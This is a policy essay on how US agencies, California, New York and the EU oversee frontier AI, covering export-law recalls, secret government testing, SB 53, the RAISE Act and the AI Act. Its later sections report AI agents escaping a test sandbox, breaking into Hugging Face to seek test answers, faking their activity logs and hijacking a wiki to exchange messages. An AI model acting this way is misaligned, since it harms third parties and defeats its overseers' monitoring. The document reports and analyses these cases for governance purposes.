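CAISI still published some findings. In July, it and the British institute released a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. The assessment involved no American company's trade secrets. But in August Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, complained that CAISI had stopped publishing findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese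 models, which the administration's AI plan had asked it to study. He also pointed to its unstable leadership. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, lost the top job after four days in April, and his successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July.

### Anthropic limits Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public because the model could find and exploit previously unknown software flaws. It gave access to about 40 organizations under a program called Project Glasswing, according to The Decoder's *The NSA is using Anthropic's most powerful AI model Mythos*. The program was meant to give defenders time to find and repair weaknesses before attackers had comparable tools. Some observers were skeptical, and a company can benefit from describing its product as too powerful to sell.

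No law required Anthropic to hold the model back. The announcement alarmed Washington, according to NPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). David Sacks, an investor who advises President Trump on technology, later said that Amodei had "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon". Anthropic's restraint could gain only limited time, because OpenAI and other developers introduced models with similar abilities within months (Defense One, 2026).

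### The order of June 2

Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI on June 2. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to set up classified benchmarks that measure how well a model can carry out advanced cyber operations. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials, which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

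A developer may then choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it goes to "other trusted partners". These are organizations, such as operators of critical infrastructure, that the government helps select and that receive the model early to strengthen their defenses. The 30 days come before this first limited release, so the general public may wait considerably longer.

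The order moved the center of testing from a civilian science agency toward an intelligence agency. The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, is only one of the bodies the three lead agencies must consult. The benchmarks cover only cyber abilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would not become a covered model for that reason.

Trump ruled out using these provisions to create any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Some officials had wanted a mandatory system. Sacks secured a voluntary one with a short, 30-day window, according to a source quoted in Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026). But the order left every agency's existing legal powers intact, so an official who wanted to block a model could still look for authority elsewhere.

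Lawyers doubted from the start that companies would feel free to decline. Levi and colleagues warned that a developer that stayed out might find it harder to win government contracts, get federal help with cybersecurity or become a trusted partner itself. Ropes & Gray (2026), another law firm, called the order voluntary in form but noted how much machinery it set up for reviewing models. NIH put similar pressure on biotechnology companies, which could ignore its DNA rules but wanted good relations with federal officials. The pressure on AI developers is probably stronger, because the agencies that run the tests can also be large customers.

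### Three days on the market

On June 9 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and gave a smaller group access to Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted. In the weeks before the launch, the US government, the UK institute, several private organizations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours trying to defeat Fable's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). None found a universal jailbreak, meaning a method that gets around the safeguards across a wide range of tasks. Anthropic warned at the launch that someone would probably find one eventually.

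At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12, Anthropic received a government directive to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, including people living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the directive did not order a general shutdown. Anthropic turned both models off for everyone instead of trying to sort its customers by nationality.

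The letter cited national security without giving details. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around some of Fable's safeguards. Fear had been growing since April that hackers could use such models against important computer networks. Because the government explained so little, the public knows its reasons mostly from Anthropic, which had an interest in making them look weak.

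Anthropic objected that the verbal evidence it had received showed only a narrow jailbreak. It reviewed a demonstration and concluded that the model had found a few minor flaws that were already known. It wrote that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. Anthropic argued that no developer can yet make a model that resists every jailbreak, so recalling a product over a narrow one would stop nearly all new releases if officials applied the same rule to every developer.

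The comparison with GPT-5.5 is the strongest of these objections. If Fable gave attackers nothing they couldn't already get from other models, withdrawing it protected nobody. But a few minor flaws do not show the limit of what a method could achieve, and officials may have known things they would not put in a letter. Anthropic's point about imperfect safeguards can also support the opposite conclusion, that companies should give fewer people access to models this capable. To be consistent, officials who believed that would have had to restrict Anthropic's competitors too.

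*Anthropic Employees and Industry Experts Allege Trump's Model Meddling is Targeted* (Caffier, 2026) reports that critics, including some Anthropic employees, called the directive targeted and unreasonable. Their suspicion was understandable, since the administration was then fighting Anthropic in two courts over the supply-chain designation. But two weeks later the administration also asked OpenAI to limit its next model, so hostility to Anthropic cannot be the whole explanation.

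On June 26 the government allowed Mythos 5 to return, but only for "a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers." It lifted the controls on June 30, 18 days after imposing them.

The episode also showed that a company gains little legal protection by submitting to tests. Government examiners had tested Fable for weeks, but they had no power to approve it, so their work could not shield Anthropic from a different department's order three days after the launch. The NRC can also shut down a reactor it has licensed, but it has to give its reasons, and the owner can ask for a hearing.

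### Why the government used export law

Export law gave officials one of the few existing powers they could use in an afternoon. No statute let them block a model's release because it was dangerous, and Trump had just declined to create a licensing system. But the Commerce Department can tell a single company by letter that a particular product needs an export license, without writing a new regulation or asking for public comment. Congress has also exempted most export-control decisions from the law that companies usually use to challenge federal agencies in court.

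Export rules also apply within the United States, through what is called a deemed export. If a company in California shares controlled technology with a foreign engineer in its own office, the law treats this as an export to the engineer's home country. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, describes the June directive as the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model on national security grounds.

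Export controls work best when a physical product crosses a border and the seller knows who is buying it. Fable 5's customers send requests over the internet and get answers back, often through other software, without ever receiving the model. A sales program or coding tool can pass requests to Claude automatically, as Greenberg Traurig notes, so a company might need to know the nationality of everyone who uses any connected program, and few businesses keep such records.

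Nationality was also the wrong criterion. The concern was that people could get around the model's safeguards, and an American criminal could do that as easily as a foreign one. As written, the ban on all foreign nationals also covered allies. It would have shut out the British institute's non-American staff, who had helped test the safeguards, and any foreign engineers at Anthropic who might have worked on a repair.

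An order about access also does not specify what a developer must fix. A safety regulator would normally name the defect and the standard for returning to service, as the NRC did with plants it had closed. Anthropic received a letter without specifics and had to negotiate. The encryption disputes of the 1990s involved a similar mismatch, when officials used a munitions list to control software that anyone could copy.

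The main advantage of export law was speed. If Fable had made serious attacks much easier, waiting for Congress or a long hearing would have been dangerous. The directive showed that the US government can stop the sale of a private company's model within hours. This worked because Anthropic runs its models on computers it controls and was willing to comply. The government could not have used the same directive to recall a model whose weights people had already downloaded, or one that belonged to a Chinese company.

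### Approved customers and an unpublished framework

On June 26, the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI announced that only customers approved by the administration could use its new GPT-5.6 Sol. It was acting on a government request and said that such a process should not become the long-term default (O'Brien, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, 2026). A source told Axios that OpenAI had been working with officials on the release since before Anthropic withdrew its models (*Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026), so fear of a similar directive does not fully explain its cooperation. But any company that received a request after June 12 knew that refusing might lead to such a directive.

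The administration then extended its role in choosing customers. Anthropic and OpenAI had previously decided who got early access to their most powerful models. In July, two people told CNBC that officials were now dictating this, according to a copy of the story in ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). A White House official replied that it does not provide approvals for private companies' AI releases. Both accounts could be accurate, since choosing a model's first customers is different from approving its launch, but the two might have much the same effect on a company waiting for permission to serve its customers. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* described trusted-partner status as one of the most sought-after memberships in corporate America.

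The White House also launched the clearinghouse that the June order had called for, about two weeks late. Agencies and companies use it to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of repairs. The testing framework took longer. On August 4 officials reviewed a draft with several large companies and said they would not publish it. They finalized it that month, and it was still secret on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

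Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from people who attended the August meetings. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. During the 30 days, the model would stay in a high-security environment with limits on employees' access and detailed logs of who used it. Officials from several parts of the administration would join the review.

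Officials excluded open models, whose weights anyone can download. These models may be less capable than the best closed ones, but testing them before release is especially valuable because nobody can recall published weights. Officials also encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release. That saves testers from examining versions that will change, but it leaves out the period when a company may already be relying on a powerful model internally.

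The secrecy may keep away companies that were not invited to the briefings, because they know too little about the process, according to Semafor. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favors light regulation, called the process a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Lawmakers attacked the administration's approach as "ad-hoc" (Tucker, 2026, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*). Someone later sued for the testing framework records under the Freedom of Information Act, and the White House cyber office withheld all 30 records it had found (Reed, 2026, *White House withholds AI testing framework records*).

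In September the White House also asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold models back from British testers until American systems were secure, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). Withholding a powerful hacking tool while defenders prepare makes some sense, but the British institute is a second, independent government tester, and delaying its access reduces the chance of catching something the Americans missed.

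### Clayton's task force

On October 4 Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers and competition, co-leads it, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026). Trump said it would consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations, infrastructure operators and AI companies, according to *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (Associated Press, 2026). That is a much wider group than the companies invited to discuss the framework in August.

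The task force had adopted its charter by mid-October, according to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force began a 120-day timetable, which runs into February 2027, and told AI companies to report incidents, warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". A White House task force cannot by itself create a legal duty to report, so its influence, like that of the testing framework, depends on what companies think the government might do to them if they refuse.

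### Models that officials turned down

VandeHei reported on December 6 that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and occasionally slows their release. He compared this to "a secret regulatory regime" and wrote that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models", though he did not attribute those decisions to the NSA alone. He also thought the agency's hidden role had almost certainly influenced the choice of Clayton, who oversees the intelligence agencies.

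He did not name the models, explain what a rejection involved or identify the law behind it. Some of them could be Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6, whose restrictions were public. But he wrote that officials keep this heavier regulation secret, which suggests that there were others. If so, the government has been exercising something close to the preclearance power that Trump's order disclaimed. The law does not require a license from a company that voluntarily submits a model and accepts the government's decision, even if the company would not dare to release the model without approval.

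VandeHei thought the cooperation was smart and proactive. Secrecy has advantages. A published benchmark could show attackers which techniques the NSA considers most dangerous, and news that a model had failed could make it a target for thieves. Companies may also admit weaknesses more readily in private, as nuclear plant operators do with INPO. Officials can change a secret test quickly when models improve, whereas a threshold that Congress writes into law may soon be outdated.

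INPO's private reviews, however, had a public regulator behind them. When its criticism failed to fix Peach Bottom, the NRC could close the plant with a public order. The AI reviewers have no such regulator behind them, and outsiders cannot tell whether they are too strict, too lenient or biased. A rejected developer cannot point to a published standard it met. Customers who use a model that officials allowed cannot find out what the tests covered. If an official favored one company over a competitor, or punished one for criticizing the president, the proof would be in secret records.

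In its June statement, Anthropic proposed a statute and accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". This was a notable concession from a company that had just withdrawn its two newest models because of a government order, though a predictable process would also benefit a developer that already spends heavily on testing. Congress was considering bills on frontier AI in late 2026 but had not passed one.

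Congress could pass a statute that keeps the test questions classified but requires officials to publish the categories of risk, the deadline for a decision and the number of models they have blocked. It could let a company appeal to judges who can see the secret evidence. Judges already review classified material in other national security cases, so appeals would add some delay but would not reveal the tests. The statute could also require tests of models from companies that would rather not volunteer, including companies that publish their models' weights.

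The present system is faster and easier to change, and it may have stopped something dangerous. It also leaves the companies as almost the only outsiders who could report a bad decision. They want government contracts and a say in who receives their models, so their silence is weak evidence that the decisions have been fair.

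## Disclosure and market laws in California, New York and the European Union

Congress has not passed a law on frontier AI, but California, New York and the European Union have, and these laws bind developers whether or not they consent. The two state laws mainly require companies to disclose information, while the EU law also lets officials keep a model off the European market.

All three laws cover companies based partly on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A company can estimate this number before training, so it can know which rules will apply. Compute is only a rough guide to danger, because a better training method can produce an equally capable model with fewer operations.

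### California's SB 53

In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. It would have required yearly outside audits of the leading AI companies and a "kill switch" for their models, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Wiener then introduced a narrower bill, SB 53, which left out both requirements. Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026.

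The law, whose full text is in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who trains, or starts to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. Most of the law's duties apply to "large frontier developers", whose corporate group had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it decides whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe, which safeguards it applies and how it uses outside evaluators. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. An incident counts only if the model gave expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user. When the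 developer releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and of outsiders' role in them. It may black out trade secrets and security details.

The state sets no safety standard. Each company writes its own framework and has to follow it, so a company can limit its obligations by promising little. But the law forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, so breaking a published promise is riskier than it was when the frameworks were voluntary.

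A frontier developer of any size must report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, the company has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Only four kinds of event count:

- Someone steals or tampers with model weights, and a person is hurt or killed.
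- A catastrophic risk, as the law defines it, causes actual harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and a person is hurt or killed.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

The public cannot obtain the reports through a public records request, and even legislators may get redacted copies, as CalMatters (2025) reported. From January 1, 2027, the emergency office must send the governor and legislature a yearly summary that does not identify the companies.

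SB 53 also protects employees who report dangers, but only those whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents. A company may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a specific and substantial danger or a violation of the law, or bar them by contract from doing so. SB 53 does not list journalists among the protected recipients. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and share its reports with their directors every quarter. If an employee shows that a warning contributed to a dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Employees outside these risk roles have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which covers reports of illegal conduct but may not cover a danger that breaks no rule.

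Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of the revenue at which a company counts as large. The penalty applies only to large developers, so a smaller developer that hides an incident breaks the law but risks no fine under it.

### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 after the legislature agreed to revise it. She signed the revised version in March 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. Its thresholds and definitions come from California's law. *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), an analysis by the law firm DWT, sets out where the two laws differ.

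New York gives companies 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. The 72 hours start when the company reasonably believes an incident happened. The reports will go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which has regulated banks' cybersecurity for almost a decade. The office can also write further rules. Large developers have to register with it before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, name certain owners, and share the office's operating costs, much as nuclear companies pay for the NRC.

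The amended text published by the New York State Senate sets a maximum fine of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, though DWT gives $1 million as the starting fine. As in California, the attorney general brings the case. People harmed by a violation cannot sue under the act, according to IRMI, a publisher on risk and insurance. The final version lacks the whistleblower protections and outside audits of earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. New York's general labor law already protects employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, so the loss of the whistleblower protections matters less than it seems.

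New York could go further than California by setting minimum standards for the frameworks. A bill Senator Gounardes introduced in May (New York State Senate, 2026) would require the new office to adopt those standards by July 2028.

### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act covers companies anywhere in the world that place a general-purpose model on the European market. It has no revenue threshold. Every provider must keep technical documentation, inform businesses that build on its model, respect copyright law and publish a summary of its training data. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, poses a "systemic risk". Its provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold, test the model, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents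 "without undue delay".

These broadly worded duties have applied since August 2025. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted, turns them into detailed commitments on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused. A company that does not sign must show another way that it complies. Signatories send the Commission's AI Office a risk report by the time a model with systemic risk goes on sale. They also accept deadlines for a first incident report: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

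EU whistleblower law protects workers, including contractors, who report violations of the Act. It therefore covers many more people than SB 53, though it may do little for an engineer in San Francisco, because European countries apply it through their own courts. The AI Office has set up whistleblower and complaint tools, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

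On August 2, 2026, the European Commission gained the power to evaluate an AI model, restrict its sale and fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). Since August 10, an implementing regulation, available from the Future of Life Institute, has governed how companies must give officials access to a model. The Commission's model evaluation unit had only 36 staff in July, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026).

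On August 24 the AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models (Constantin 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

### A failure inside the company

Many of these duties begin when a company sells or releases a model. SB 53 requires a public report when a company "deploys" a model, meaning it makes the model available to outsiders for more than development or testing. New York uses the same trigger, and the EU's duties depend on a company placing a model on the market. A company may use a powerful model internally for months before then, for example to write software or help develop the next model.

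California and New York cover part of this period. A large developer's framework must explain how it reviews the risks before using a model extensively inside the company, how it protects unreleased weights, and how it manages the risk that a model evades oversight. Every three months, the developer must also send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. In California, it can choose another reasonable schedule by notifying the emergency office in writing, while in New York the state has to agree. The words "any assessment" leave a gap, since a company that has made no new assessment has nothing to summarize.

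Suppose a company with $2 billion in revenue trains a model using three times the American compute threshold. It never releases the model but uses it to maintain its own software. One night the model falsifies the logs that record its actions, breaks into an outside payroll firm and deletes the firm's records. The damage comes to $40 million, and nobody is hurt.

In California, the company does not have to publish a report on the model because it never released it. The damage is far below $1 billion and no one was injured, which rules out three of the four kinds of critical incident. The falsified logs could still fit the fourth, in which a model deceives its developer, but the company must decide whether they show "materially increased catastrophic risk". If so, it has 15 days to tell the state. Otherwise it may never report the break-in, because the quarterly summaries cover risk assessments,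 not incidents. The attorney general could challenge the company's decision only after learning of the incident, perhaps from a member of the risk team.

New York applies the same test with a 72-hour deadline, but its law less clearly covers this model. DWT says the act applies to developers that make their models available in New York, while MultiState says it applies to models developed or operated there. A company that sells other models in New York but keeps this one on servers in Texas could argue that the act does not cover it.

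The EU's claim is weaker still. According to the Act's preamble, the duties do not apply to a company's own model if the company uses it only for internal processes that are not essential to a product for others and do not affect people's rights. The Commission could argue that the duties apply here, because deleted payroll records could affect people's rights and the software may support something the company sells. That would be hard to argue if the payroll firm had no European customers. If the Act did apply, a company that had signed the Code would have five days to report the breach.

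If the model had instead shut down a hospital's computers and a patient had died, both states would clearly require a report from a company their laws cover, within 24 hours if other patients were still in danger. Whether EU law applied would still depend on how the company used the model and whom it affected. The EU has the largest fines of the three, but its authority over a model that a company uses only internally is the least certain.

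### Agents that got out of their tests

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes how it happened. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, so it had turned off the filters that normally stop them from attacking computers. The models ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only outside link was a service that fetched software packages. They found a previously unknown flaw in that service and moved between machines until they reached one with internet access. They then attacked Hugging Face, reasoning that it might have the answers to the test. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI traced the attack to its own tests. Anthropic also disclosed that a Claude model had reached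 the internet during tests and gained unauthorized access to three organizations.

California officials concluded that OpenAI did not have to report the attack. Jonathan Snow of the emergency office testified at an August 10 hearing that it "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. KQED reported that SB 53 excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running, but the law excludes only tests designed to make a model deceive its developer, and OpenAI's was designed to measure hacking.

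Later evidence made the state's conclusion more debatable. In late August METR and Redwood Research, two AI research organizations that OpenAI had let investigate the attack, reported that about 700 agents had taken part and that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. Faking the logs could count as deception under the fourth category if it also showed materially increased catastrophic risk. The investigators had agreed not to examine how well OpenAI responded, so the state could not rely on their work alone to judge the company.

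Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced an investigation into the attack. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said at the hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

In Europe, the dispute is over the AI Act's research exemption, which covers research, testing and development of a model before a company places it on the market or puts it into service. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He thought it was a stretch to claim that an agent's escape meant a company had put it into service. An unnamed Commission official replied that the Commission would not enforce the rules during testing, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares this to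 a virus escaping from a laboratory, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarizes the Euronews report. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the attack affected customers in the EU.

The text of the Act gives each side some support. The exemption covers "any" testing before a model goes on sale, which favors Scannell. But it does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and a model that breaks into a live company is operating in the real world. The Act defines real-world testing as a deliberate trial, however, and OpenAI had not planned one, which weakens the Commission's case.

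DIGITAL SME, an association of small technology companies, argues in *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* that one of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was a released product available in Europe, so its provider already had duties under the Act. This would be a strong argument if the model was on the European market when the agents escaped. OpenAI released it on June 26, but only to customers approved by the US administration, and the agents' activity ran from June into July. The other model was more capable and had not been released.

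OpenAI's conduct suggests that it did not want to rely on the exemption, although reporting an incident does not concede that the Act applies. According to a headline linked from Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face hack under the AI Act. It also filed an incident report about a separate case from the spring, in which its agents took over a disused German wiki to exchange messages, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The Commission would not say when it received that report, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI met the requirement to report without undue delay.

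The AI Office found that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered were insufficient, and it asked both companies for more information. As of December 6, it had not opened a formal investigation of either company. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that investigations could begin in December or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson would confirm only that officials were assessing the replies.

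If the Commission fines either company, EU judges may have to decide what the exemption covers. If they side with the companies, a developer could cause serious damage during a test without breaking the AI Act, although other laws, such as those on hacking, might still apply. If they side with the Commission, developers would have a strong reason to secure their tests, but they could also become more reluctant to run the realistic hacking tests that reveal dangerous abilities.

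### Federal preemption

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides, or preempts, a state law that conflicts with it. An executive order normally cannot do this by itself, so President Trump's order on a national AI policy told federal agencies to challenge state laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to DWT. The administration has also asked Congress to preempt state laws, including those on AI development. DWT thought the California and New York laws could be prime targets.

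SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it or where it strictly conflicts with a federal agency's contract with a developer. Its definition of catastrophic risk also excludes lawful activity of the federal government. A Pentagon contract could therefore override parts of the law for military work. The law also bars California cities from passing rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, so a city could not regulate AI companies in this area as Cambridge, Massachusetts, regulated DNA laboratories in the 1970s.

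Supporters of preemption argue that companies should not have to follow 50 different sets of rules for a product they sell nationwide. But New York has copied most of California's text, so frontier developers face two similar laws. Some Democrats also prefer national rules. Representatives Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, who had opposed SB 1047, told Mission Local after the Hugging Face attack that they did not regret opposing it. Khanna wants a federal institute that would regulate reinforcement learning, the training method he blames for the attack. If Congress overrode the state laws without imposing duties of its own, companies could again decide which dangerous failures to report.

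### The Anthropic draft and Amodei's plan

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and outside evaluators would not need a license. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic conceded that the wording of this provision was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

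The court requirement would have protected companies from abrupt orders like the one that took Claude Fable 5 off the market. But it would also have made officials prove an imminent danger using evidence held mostly by the company. If nobody licensed the evaluators, a developer might have hired whichever one was easiest to satisfy.

In November, Amodei outlined broader legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Frontier companies would have to assess their risks and accept outside testing. Evaluators would work inside the companies, like the NRC's resident inspectors. The government could block risky training. After building a much stronger model, a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help develop the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

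The plan would cover much of what the state and EU laws miss. Evaluators inside a company could see how it uses an unreleased model without waiting for a quarterly summary. The waiting period applies directly to internal use, and the power over training would let officials act before there was a product to sell. The plan's effect would depend on details such as who pays the evaluators, whether they can publish, and what evidence the government needs to stop a training run.

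### Do these rules favor the largest companies?

Sacks, the Trump adviser, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation for its own benefit, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg*. The worry is reasonable because a company that already employs safety researchers and lawyers can meet new requirements more cheaply than a newcomer, and it can press lawmakers to adopt the practices it already follows. According to SB 53's findings, the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily.

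Supporters of these laws can answer that small companies are mostly exempt. Few firms can afford to train a model with 10^26 operations, and most of the duties in the state laws apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Writing a framework costs little compared with the hundreds of millions of dollars needed to develop a leading model. Amodei's waiting period would also burden the companies with the strongest models most, and competitors could use the time to catch up.

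The companies' lobbying also does not fully fit the charge that they want safety rules to keep newcomers out. OpenAI's leaders opposed SB 1047, although it would have applied to their competitors too, and called for a stronger SB 53 only after the Hugging Face attack. If they had mainly wanted to keep newcomers out, they would have had reason to support SB 1047.

The charge is more convincing against particular provisions. A shortage of approved evaluators, for example, could delay a newcomer much longer than an established company that has already arranged its testing. The exemptions also leave a safety gap. California's legislators acknowledged that smaller developers, or models behind the frontier, might one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. Lowering the thresholds would close that gap but put more of the burden on the small companies that Sacks's argument is meant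 to protect.

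## OpenAI under charity law, lawsuits and investors

Laws much older than SB 53 also apply to AI companies. A company is a legal person, so it must follow its charter, customers and third parties can sue it, and shareholders can demand information. OpenAI is the clearest example because it began as a charity, and two state attorneys general still supervise the charity that controls it.

### From charity to public benefit corporation

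Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. Its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most work as well as people, benefits all of humanity. Its leaders later decided that donations could not pay for enough computing power. A nonprofit has no shares to sell, so in 2019 they created a company under the nonprofit's control and capped its investors' profits. The first investors could earn up to 100 times their money, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. Microsoft invested $1 billion that year and billions more later.

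On November 17, 2023, the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman as chief executive. The directors said that he had not been "consistently candid" with them but gave no examples. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and anyone who left with him, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board. The board had the legal authority to dismiss him, but the staff could have continued the work at Microsoft, leaving the board in charge of an almost empty company. The directors also lost support because they did not explain their decision further.

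The dispute set off OpenAI's effort to restructure, according to Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*. Investors also wanted a new structure, and in October 2024 they put in $6.6 billion on terms that let them ask for their money back if OpenAI did not convert within two years. That December, OpenAI proposed to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit, and to have a separate nonprofit do charitable work. Not For Private Gain, a coalition that campaigned against the plan, pointed out that this nonprofit would have had no explicit connection to AI safety.

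### Why two states could set conditions

A charity has no owners to sue directors who misuse its assets, so states give that job to their attorneys general. In Delaware the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general supervises charities that do business or hold assets in the state, including those incorporated elsewhere. Either official could have asked a court to block the conversion, and a long case would have endangered the funding that depended on it. This gave them bargaining power over OpenAI that did not depend on any AI law.

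Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings opened her review in October 2024 and hired her own lawyers and financial adviser. California Attorney General Rob Bonta was also investigating, and in April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations petitioned him to protect the charity's assets. OpenAI replied in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that the petition advanced "serious misconceptions", but that same month it agreed to leave the nonprofit in control.

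Both attorneys general let a revised plan go ahead in October 2025. The plan removed the caps on investors' profits, according to Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received shares in the company that were worth close to $200 billion by September 2026.

### What OpenAI promised

The terms are in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), and Jennings announced a similar list. The foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them. The company needs the foundation's written approval to change its mission, make a major sale of assets or create new shares that carry a vote on directors. These rights last as long as the foundation holds a special class of stock, which only its own board can decide to give up.

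On safety and security, OpenAI's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits. This duty is stricter than that of directors at other public benefit corporations, who balance the two.

The foundation also keeps the Safety and Security Committee, which reviews how the company develops and releases models. The committee can require changes or halt a release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. A contract with the company gives it an effective right of approval over actions related to safety and security. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot be a director of the company, but he can attend all its board meetings and receives the same information as its directors.

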